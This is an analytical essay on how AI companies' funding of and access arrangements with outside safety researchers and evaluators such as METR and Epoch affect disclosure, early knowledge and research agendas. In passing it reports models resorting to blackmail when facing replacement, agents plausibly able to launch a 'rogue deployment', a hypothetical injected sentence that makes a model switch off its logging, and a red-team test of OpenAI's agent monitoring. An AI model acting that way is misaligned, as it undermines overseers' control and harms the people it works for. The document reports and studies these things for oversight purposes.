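The usage policy is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules passes an unpublished threshold. An ordinary business might break the rules in one prompt out of many thousands, while a group that studies dangerous requests might do so in 3,000 out of 10,000, because those prompts are its experiment. The group therefore looks much worse than a criminal who hides a few harmful requests among ordinary ones.

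The exemption for close collaborators of Anthropic staff avoids this problem. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the collaborator's account so that its enforcement team knows about the research. This is a sensible precaution, since the employee can vouch for the researchers. But it also means that every exempted project has someone inside Anthropic closely involved in it, and that a stranger with an equally good experiment has no equivalent route outside the jailbreak bounty programme.

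In 2024 Shayne Longpre and a large group of academics and other researchers proposed a more general solution called a safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly (the legal part), and not to suspend their accounts (the technical part). The group suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified, to keep out impostors without letting companies choose their own critics.

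Anthropic's current terms for credits offer only a few researchers something like the technical part of the 2024 proposal. The label on a collaborator's account separates a researcher from an attacker before enforcement begins, which was the proposal's aim. But the proposal would have let an outsider vouch for a researcher whom nobody at Anthropic knew, while the credit programme requires an employee to make the request.

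### How METR's terms have changed

METR has worked with frontier laboratories for longer than most evaluators and has published much of what it agreed to. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under nondisclosure agreements. It had neither a right nor a duty to report its findings outside the laboratories, and no one had formally agreed that those findings would affect a release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* calls this work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". METR published it because people had started to treat METR as an auditor. Someone who knew only that METR had tested GPT-4 might have been reassured, without realising that METR could not have warned the public if the test had gone badly.

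By 2025 METR was publishing full reports, but companies still had a say in some of them. OpenAI reviewed the text of METR's GPT-5 evaluation before it was published. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what had been removed: details and exact wording of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that a company review was reasonable for a public document that did not claim to be formal oversight, and that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list makes the second claim fairly believable, though another researcher might have drawn a different conclusion from the reasoning extracts.

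Anthropic began to show METR more than it showed the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage human work. It gave METR an unredacted report again in March 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a section on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. This arrangement lets an outsider at least compare what a company knows with what it publishes.

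In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published the original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences between the two. This is evidence that an evaluator who relies on a company's cooperation can criticise it in public. It is weaker evidence of how often such criticism is published, because any review that a company had blocked would not be public.

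The *Frontier Risk Report* changed the terms again. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which gave its judgment of the industry. The companies had no right to approve this report, but METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. During that week, METR made small corrections and added some information the companies offered.

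METR conceded a good deal in return. Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. METR has been frank that the pilot was therefore not designed to hold companies firmly to account. A hypothetical case makes the problem clear. Suppose ten companies join, four of them get bad results, and two of those four leave quietly. The public reads about eight companies, two of which did badly, so the failure rate appears to be 25 per cent when it was really 40. More generally, if a share *b* of companies do badly and a share *q* of those leave, the rate that readers see is

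b(1 − q) / (1 − bq).

If every company with a bad result withdraws, the published rate of bad results is zero, even if nobody changes the report's text. The four companies in the actual report all stayed, but readers can't tell from the list of names whether a fifth started and withdrew.

The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it described this judgment as subjective. It did not note the removal of some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims.

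METR explained in the same report why it accepted this. It depends on strong working relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that these influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped a criticism of a company when it could not firmly support the criticism and the point had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

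Few organisations admit this much about themselves. The admission establishes that relationships affected METR's choices about what to contest and what to include, but not that METR changed a finding about risk. An editor with no relationship to protect might also cut a weak and irrelevant claim. But an evaluator who wants to keep a company's goodwill will judge more claims to be weak and irrelevant than one who doesn't, and may not notice doing so.

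Having to argue for each disclosure also leads evaluators to publish less. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by someone who had just run such a process with several companies, complained that evaluators must justify in advance "every scrap of information they would like to share publicly". When secrecy is the default, an evaluator with limited time will argue for the facts that matter most and let others go. Readers then get less detail and context, even if the company never refuses an important request.

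### A veto, then no veto, then heavy redaction

In October and November 2026, METR published work on Anthropic under different terms. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the embedded team. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

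Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, without revealing what they cover. These details come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company's announcement at length. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over the team's conclusions.

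Five days later, METR published a review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work before the announcement and did not have the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. These terms were among the most restrictive METR has described, but they had almost no visible effect on the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording and minor points of clarity and method in response to its comments, but none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

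On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could not stop METR's conclusions from appearing, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors.

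METR used its right to tell readers about this. It could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared the same day under the same terms. In it, METR disagreed with Anthropic and found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

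These terms differ from the ones announced in October. Anthropic had described narrow categories of redaction, whereas METR wrote that in the November assessment the company could redact "any non-public information". The two organisations may have agreed the assessment separately from the embedded team's work, which would explain the difference. A promise of narrow redaction covers only the work done under it, so the public needs to know which agreement applies to which report.

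The right to discuss redactions did have practical value. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR found in the private version. Anthropic had said publicly that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private one. Readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions and could write about the difference.

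Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a leading laboratory uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, and a faster race is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But a company would want to keep such details from its competitors even if it had no interest in safety. Outsiders cannot separate these motives without seeing the material, and METR, which has seen it, cannot show it to them.

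Readers lose the most from redaction where the evidence is hardest to interpret. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Readers could have taken METR's word for a single clear measurement without much risk, but with ambiguous evidence they have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

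A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that the science of losing control of AI is so immature that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can and let outside scientists form their own views. Cotra added that publication would make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepted that protecting companies' intellectual property would require some redactions, and acknowledged that METR itself had withheld its prompts and code when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

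Cotra also wanted evidence made public so that AI companies could learn from one another, since legal and social obstacles make private sharing difficult. Anthropic withheld evidence because it feared what other companies would learn. Both aims can be met when the evidence concerns something like a method for monitoring agents, which competitors can copy without becoming more dangerous, but not when the evidence of risk also describes how to speed up AI research. No redaction clause can resolve that conflict, although a trusted panel of outside scientists with access to the full file could at least check METR's interpretation.

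### The dismissals at OpenAI

An access agreement binds two organisations, but an evaluator learns a great deal from individual employees. At the start of October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation that the three had violated its rules for handling sensitive information. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some of this information might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

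OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October, after the three researchers had sent a letter to its safety oversight groups. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found clear policy violations. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI did not specify what the three had disclosed or to whom.

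The researchers gave a very different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He added that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

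Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people whose views it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policy. Korbak is also their only source for the link to METR, since OpenAI has not named METR as the reason.

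The dispute affects other employees regardless of who is right. An OpenAI employee questioned by an evaluator now has to consider whether answering could get them fired, and the safest course is to say little or pass the question to a lawyer. An evaluator could then have every document the contract promises and still miss what an engineer would once have mentioned in casual conversation. Anthropic's instruction to its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues addresses this directly, but its value will depend on what happens the first time an employee tells METR something the company wanted to keep private.

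OpenAI's cooperation with outside evaluators did not visibly end with the dismissals. On 22 October, METR published a report on the three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee had tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The report described new vulnerabilities. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, but OpenAI's critics could still read about the vulnerabilities afterwards.

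## What a funder learns before others do

A company that supports outside research hears regularly from people doing research. Anthropic reads applications from strangers, its staff mentor visiting fellows, and METR tells it about weaknesses in its systems before telling the public. Much of what a company hears this way is trivial or would have reached it anyway. Knowledge counts as an information advantage only if it meets four conditions: the funder learns it earlier than others or is the only one to learn it; the funder could make a better decision because of it; competitors or the public lack it in the meantime; and the funder has it because of its support.

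The last condition is the hardest to establish. Suppose OpenAI once gave the imagined university group $1,000 in credits, and the group's professor later tells a friend at OpenAI about a new result over dinner. The credits may not be why OpenAI heard early, since the friends may have been having such dinners for ten years. To show that the credits were the cause, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI would have heard without the credits.

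### A lead of six months

Suppose a research group discovers in month 0 that one harmless-looking sentence in an office document makes a model switch off its logging software in nine runs out of ten. The group tells its funder in month 1 and publishes in month 7. The funder's lead time, meaning how long it knows the result before publication, is six months.

Suppose also that the sentence works on a competitor's model, and that either company would need two months to repair the flaw. The funder finishes its repair in month 3. The competitor learns of the problem from the paper and finishes in month 9. If both companies had planned to release a new model in month 4, only the funder's would be safe from this attack. By the time the group's paper appears, the funder could also have prepared a reply for journalists, begun looking for similar sentences, and almost finished a follow-up paper. Its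 sales staff could even tell customers to ask the competitor about attacks of this kind.

Some of this is good for the public. When attackers read the paper in month 7, they can't use the sentence against the funder's customers, but they have two months to use it against the competitor's. The result depends on whom the group tells, and when:

| What the group does | Funder's repair | Competitor's repair | Time when attackers can read about an unrepaired flaw |
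|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes in month 1 without warning anyone | Month 3 | Month 3 | Two months, for both companies' customers |
| Tells only the funder in month 1 and publishes in month 7 | Month 3 | Month 9 | Two months, for the competitor's customers |
| Tells both companies in month 1 and publishes in month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |

On these assumptions, the public does best when the group tells both companies and publishes as soon as both have finished their repairs. The funder has no advantage over its competitor, though both companies still know about the flaw two months before everyone else. If the group tells only the funder, secrecy after month 3 no longer helps the funder's customers. It still protects the competitor's customers from attackers who get their ideas from papers, but the competitor can't begin its repair, and an attacker who finds the sentence independently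 can use it until month 9.

Delaying publication is much harder to defend when attackers couldn't use the result. If the group found that models behave better when they recognise a test, the funder would know for six months that its published test results were probably too favourable, while customers and regulators went on relying on them.

### Proposals, drafts and private reports

Funders who read proposals can learn about research before it starts. The first round of the Alignment Project received 800-odd applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute. Anyone who read them all would know what a large part of the field hoped to do next, and which ideas had occurred to many groups at once. The institute's announcement doesn't give OpenAI, Anthropic or the other backers a role in assessing the proposals, but it doesn't rule out their reading them,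 so the project is only a possible source of early knowledge.

When a company runs its own programme, its staff have to read the applications. Anthropic's AI for Science Program, for example, gives credits for scientific research, though it is not a safety programme. Under its official rules, everyone who applies acknowledges that Anthropic may have developed or commissioned something similar or identical, and waives any claim that results from the similarity. The rules refer to Anthropic's privacy policy but contain no promise to keep research ideas confidential. They also limit Anthropic's total liability, as far as the law allows, to the lesser of $1,000 and the value of the credits awarded, which is zero for a rejected applicant.

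Such a waiver has an innocent purpose. An engineer who has worked on an idea for a year shouldn't face a lawsuit because an applicant described the same idea last week. The waiver doesn't give Anthropic permission to copy applicants' ideas, but an applicant who suspected copying would find it hard to investigate, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways to make a company produce its records.

Proposals give a funder very early knowledge that competitors lack, but its usefulness is doubtful because most proposals describe work that may fail, and a good idea for an experiment is usually much less useful than the result. Progress reports are more valuable because they contain results, including some that are never published. If a university group tries three ways to detect suspicion in a model's activations and only one works, its paper may describe only that one. A funder that hears about all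 three can avoid the two that failed, while a competitor might spend months on each. The funder keeps this advantage even after the paper is published. This is an inference from how research works, though, and no public record shows a laboratory benefiting this way.

Drafts are more reliable than progress reports but arrive later. METR gave companies a week's notice of its *Frontier Risk Report*, which was enough time to prepare a public response but not to fix most weaknesses in a monitoring system.

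Each company in that pilot had learned the most important things long before outsiders did, from METR's private report to it. METR's public conclusion was that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The information was useful, and the companies had it because they had given METR access, so it meets all four conditions.

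The companies' advantage here is mainly over the public, since the process did not obviously favour any of the four. Early knowledge is also much of the point of an evaluation, since a company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The worry is that a company could learn of a serious problem and decide to keep operating as before, and for a while nobody outside could object.

### FrontierMath

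The best-documented case of a laboratory getting private access to work it paid for involves a test of mathematical ability, not safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the test, FrontierMath, from original problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps almost all the problems secret because a model that had seen the answers in training could repeat them without doing any mathematics.

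The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. It can see every problem and the solutions to 250 of them, or 83 per cent. Epoch withholds the solutions to the other 50, the held-out set. Epoch may test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

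Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model the next month. The first version of the FrontierMath paper, dated 7 November, didn't mention OpenAI's funding. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. Epoch updated the paper to disclose the funding the same day. For the 43 days in between, readers could not tell that a company whose models would be tested on the benchmark had paid for it. Epoch did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see them.

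The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch has accepted that it should have done so more systematically, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that it "should have pushed harder" for the right to be open about the partnership.

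Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement, which outsiders can't check, that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. OpenAI's side more broadly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and no public evidence contradicts this. The broader denial matters because a company can benefit from a secret test without training on it. It could run the test on successive versions of a model and keep the changes that improved the score. A competitor without the problems would have to ask Epoch for each result or build its own test.

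The held-out set makes it possible to check whether a model was trained on the answers. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If the held-out problems are equally hard, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50. A model that had not been trained on the answers would solve five or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time, so a score that low would strongly suggest that it had been. But this check was not available when people most wanted it, when OpenAI announced the o3 result. Epoch was still finalising the held-out set when it published its clarification a month later.

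OpenAI had exclusive access to the material because it commissioned the work, and the material was clearly useful to a company trying to build models good at mathematics. No one has proved that OpenAI used it. The case is therefore firm evidence that a funder can gain an information advantage and keep its own role out of public view for a time, but much weaker evidence of what funders do with that advantage.

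Epoch now discloses on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42 per cent had contained errors. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but leaves fewer mathematicians able to find mistakes. OpenAI was one of the few organisations outside Epoch that could have looked for them, but it is unknown whether it found any first.

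### What usage records might reveal

API credits may also give the company early knowledge, because every experiment a recipient runs with them passes through the company's servers. If the university group sends its office task to Claude 10,000 times, the prompts and replies contain most of the study. Someone who could read them might work out the result before the group finishes its analysis.

The AI for Science rules treat these records like any other customer's, so the terms of service for the recipient's account determine what Anthropic may do with inputs and outputs. But recipients of credits must also take part in surveys and interviews, which Anthropic conducts with its own tools. Anthropic may keep the transcripts, do research on them, and publish what it learns in anonymous, aggregated form. A scientist who explains in an interview what Claude got wrong, and what they tried next,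 gives Anthropic knowledge it would not have got from an ordinary sale. The requirement to take part is the clearest contractual link between credits and learning. Anthropic probably learns more about how scientists use Claude than about their discoveries.

A dispute in biology raised the more serious possibility that a company had benefited from the contents of a researcher's conversations. Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology group in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026). Around 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for about 21 hours and picked out a family of enzymes in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Their genes sit beside a series of repeated DNA units, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that modern gene editing depends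 on. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which summarises the press coverage, adds that the team used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. It also says the team had not published its findings and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying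 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

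Some evidence suggests that Claude made the discovery independently. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that, according to the agents' records, Claude examined the DNA sequences directly and noticed the odd repeats. The paper traces this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. Its authors all work for Anthropic, but they describe a plausible way to make the discovery without Mestre's help. The system was also less obscure than Mestre's complaint might suggest. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about such systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. Two groups searching the same databases for unusual reverse transcriptases could easily find the same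 one.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, since a model could detect a repeat by itself and still treat it as important because of something in its training. An independent auditor could search the training data for the Copenhagen team's sequences and check who had opened the team's conversations. Until someone does, the public's question remains reasonable, but nothing shows that the specific denial is false.

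Even if Mestre's suspicion were correct, it would show little about research support. The reports describe his team as regular users of Claude, not grant recipients. Any risk would apply to everyone who discusses unpublished work with a commercial model. Free credits would extend that risk to researchers who could not otherwise afford to use the model so much.

After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the agents had benefited from the extensive work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, the company's coding agent. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises an article in *Science*, reports that OpenAI investigated and ruled this out for the pair's recent Codex activity. As in the biology case, the company investigated itself and the researchers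 could not inspect the records.

Such suspicions persist partly because some companies do use some conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. The report concerned a consumer product, and research accounts may have very different terms. A researcher who pastes an unpublished result into a chatbot should therefore find out which terms apply.

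### Fellowships and hiring

A company can follow the work of its own fellows without searching anyone's records. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people from outside the company spend four months on safety research, mentored by Anthropic staff. The mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and work out the details with their mentor. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months in 2025. Mentors led the pilot's projects, and the company hoped each fellow would write a paper as first or joint first author.

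Because the questions come largely from Anthropic, its staff rarely get the surprising new ideas that an outsider's proposal might bring. They get answers to their own questions as fellows produce them, so they learn of a finding before other people do, by the full time between the experiment and the paper. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, from the University of Chicago's careers service, says that fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, so Anthropic learns about their work without having to show them much of its own.

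More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from it, according to Anthropic. Their papers include a study in which 16 models from several companies worked in simulated offices and sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The study was valuable to the public, which could read about every company's models. It was probably more valuable to Anthropic in the weeks before publication, when its staff could see how competitors' models had behaved and the competitors might not yet know. Fellows also released a tool that anyone can use to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

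Up to 35 per cent of fellows have not published anything from the programme. Some will still be working on their projects, and other projects may have failed. Mentors know which projects failed and why, but outsiders mostly don't.

Anthropic has confirmed that it used a fellow's method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The method became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic uses under ASL-3, its stricter set of precautions for models that might help people make weapons. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether it adopted the method before others could read about it, so this case doesn't prove that it had an early start. An early start may be desirable when research uncovers security flaws. Fellows on another project built agents that found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the people responsible for such software need time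 to repair it before anyone publishes the details.

The programme also gives Anthropic unusually good information about people it might hire. An ordinary employer has a CV, some references and a few hours of interviews. After four months, a mentor knows whether a fellow notices mistakes, abandons a bad idea in time and can finish a paper, while competitors see only the paper. Over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time, which would be more than 70 people if all 200 fellows had finished. In an earlier job advertisement, Anthropic put the share who received an offer at over 40 per cent, and in a 2026 advertisement it gave a range of 25 to 50 per cent for previous cohorts. These figures are compatible, since cohorts vary and not everyone accepts an offer.

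This knowledge of people meets the four conditions better than anything else a laboratory can learn through its support. It is exclusive, it leads directly to a decision, competitors can't get it from a publication, and it wouldn't exist without the programme. It is also expensive. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing, or $60,000 over four months. At that rate, computing alone would cost $12 million for 200 fellows, more than the $7.5 million OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. The true figure may be quite different, because the length of the fellowship has changed and earlier cohorts may have had other budgets.

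Other organisations benefit too. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere, and they take what they have learned with them. But the scheme now recruits for more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, both of which can directly make models more capable.

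OpenAI's fellowship has no comparable figures yet because its first cohort doesn't finish until February 2027. OpenAI (2026) listed safety evaluation, the oversight of agents and severe misuse among its priority areas, and offered desks alongside other fellows at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Fellows have no access to internal systems, so they see much less of OpenAI's research than their mentors see of the fellows' work.

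### Who can use early knowledge

Early knowledge is worth little to an organisation that can't act on it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, which defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, and the firm gains much of that knowledge by doing its own research. Its research budget therefore pays both for its own discoveries and for a better understanding of everyone else's. A firm may thus have good reason to do more research when its competitors' knowledge leaks out, even though waiting and copying might seem to save money.

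Suppose the university group tells its funder that a pattern in a model's activations appears just before the model switches off the logging. A company with an interpretability team could look for the same pattern in an unreleased model that afternoon, while a company without one might not see why the result mattered and would need months to hire people who did. Frontier laboratories have large research teams in the fields they fund, so they are well placed to benefit from a short lead. Anthropic's 21-hour enzyme search gives some idea of how quickly they can follow up. A lead of two or three weeks may now be enough to run the obvious next experiments before anyone else has read the paper.

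How much a laboratory gains from hearing results early also depends on its own expertise. A laboratory with an excellent team may already have found the result, so a grantee's report would only confirm it. Early knowledge should be most valuable when the laboratory understands the subject but has not done the experiment itself.

Learning the results of a finished paper a few weeks early usually gives a funder only a minor advantage over competitors, because most safety research soon becomes public. Researchers post papers online without waiting for a journal, most of Anthropic's fellows publish, and users of Anthropic's ordinary safety credits can publish whenever they like.

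It works less well when a company has to make a decision during those weeks. In the example of the harmless-looking sentence, the model was released in month 4, so a paper in month 7 came too late to affect the release. Publication also benefits some readers more than others, because those with large research teams can do more with the same paper. A government institute with its own technical staff can make good use of it, while an office of generalist officials might not.

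The objection fails for knowledge that never reaches a paper, such as abandoned experiments, the contents of rejected proposals and the evidence that companies remove from evaluators' reports. It fails most clearly for hiring, because competitors can't learn from publications which fellows did the best work. Nobody has published systematic measurements of lead times in safety research, or of how often laboratories act on what they hear early, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The available evidence suggests it is small for most papers and larger for hiring and private evaluations.

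## How funding steers the choice of questions

A laboratory that hears about results early still depends on what researchers have chosen to study. Agenda influence lets it affect that choice too, by naming topics in a call for proposals, selecting people, deciding which models and tools they can use, or leaving some questions unfunded.

Funders steer research most visibly by naming topics. Suppose a university group wants to know whether models behave better when they recognise a test, but the only open call is about biological misuse. The group could keep its method and replace its routine office task with a request for help with a virus. It would get the money and still learn something about testing, but much less about how models behave in an ordinary office.

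The choice of whom to fund matters because researchers bring their own questions. When OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants, it required no experience in alignment and actively looked for newcomers. By contrast, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, explains in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. This saves time, but experts probably nominate people whose work resembles their own.

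Funders can exclude a question indirectly by restricting the models and tools researchers may use. In late 2024 the AI Safety Fund, the industry's shared pool, published three calls: *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024), *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) and *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024). All three limited projects to a year and required them to concern frontier models, though the biosecurity call also allowed specialised tools for biological design. The university group could not have used this money to follow one family of models for three years, or to find out whether the behaviour first appeared in small, obsolete models. Credits from Thinking Machines Lab would have let the group retrain an open model but not test ChatGPT.

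### Questions left out

Unfunded questions are the hardest to detect, because the funder may never have to refuse anything. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz described the same problem in local politics in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They objected that scholars who watched only actual decisions missed "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues. They took an example from a study of a small American town where the school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they kept quiet. Because nobody ruled against them, a scholar who read the minutes of every meeting would have found no trace of their grievances.

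A nondecision occurs when, for example, a professor never writes a proposal to study a company's lobbying because no funder seems likely to want it. If the professor submits the proposal and the company rejects it, the company has made an ordinary decision, which the professor can complain about.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. They replied that a scholar can still observe the hidden grievance and the values, rules and power relations that keep it hidden. To show that research funding is biased against a question, a scholar must therefore find people who want to ask it and something about the funding that discourages them from proposing it. A gap in a list of topics is not enough, because a call on cybersecurity that leaves out malaria doesn't reveal a bias against malaria research.

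### What the calls ask for

Four sets of calls show how differently funders describe what they want. OpenAI wrote the call for its Superalignment grants, and Thinking Machines Lab wrote its own. The AI Safety Fund issued its calls while the Meridian Institute was running it. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote the Alignment Project's agenda, *Our priority research areas*.

| Call | Topics listed | Models | Room for other ideas |
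|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | Weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight; also honesty, faithful reasoning, resistance to attack, evaluations | No restriction in the announcement | "Many other research directions" |
| AI Safety Fund, November and December 2024 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content | Frontier models, plus biological design tools in one call | Other topics within each subject |
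| Thinking Machines Lab, August 2026 | Making models safer to open, how alignment fails, measuring and forecasting risk | Models with published weights | A list "non-exhaustive on purpose" |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | Stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions; designing systems that do not attempt them | No restriction in the stated goals | Any project that addresses either goal |

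Both companies that wrote their own calls put their concerns first. OpenAI began its list with weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of a paper it published the same day. Thinking Machines Lab had recently released two models with open weights, and its whole call is about such models. One of its topics is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. A low estimate would support the company's decision to publish weights and a high one would count against it, so the company chose a question that matters to its business without deciding the answer in advance.

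The AI Safety Fund also gave applicants reading lists. The biosecurity list has nine items, including one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, both of which pay into the fund. This is mild influence, but a newcomer may well start with those papers and adopt their framing of the problem.

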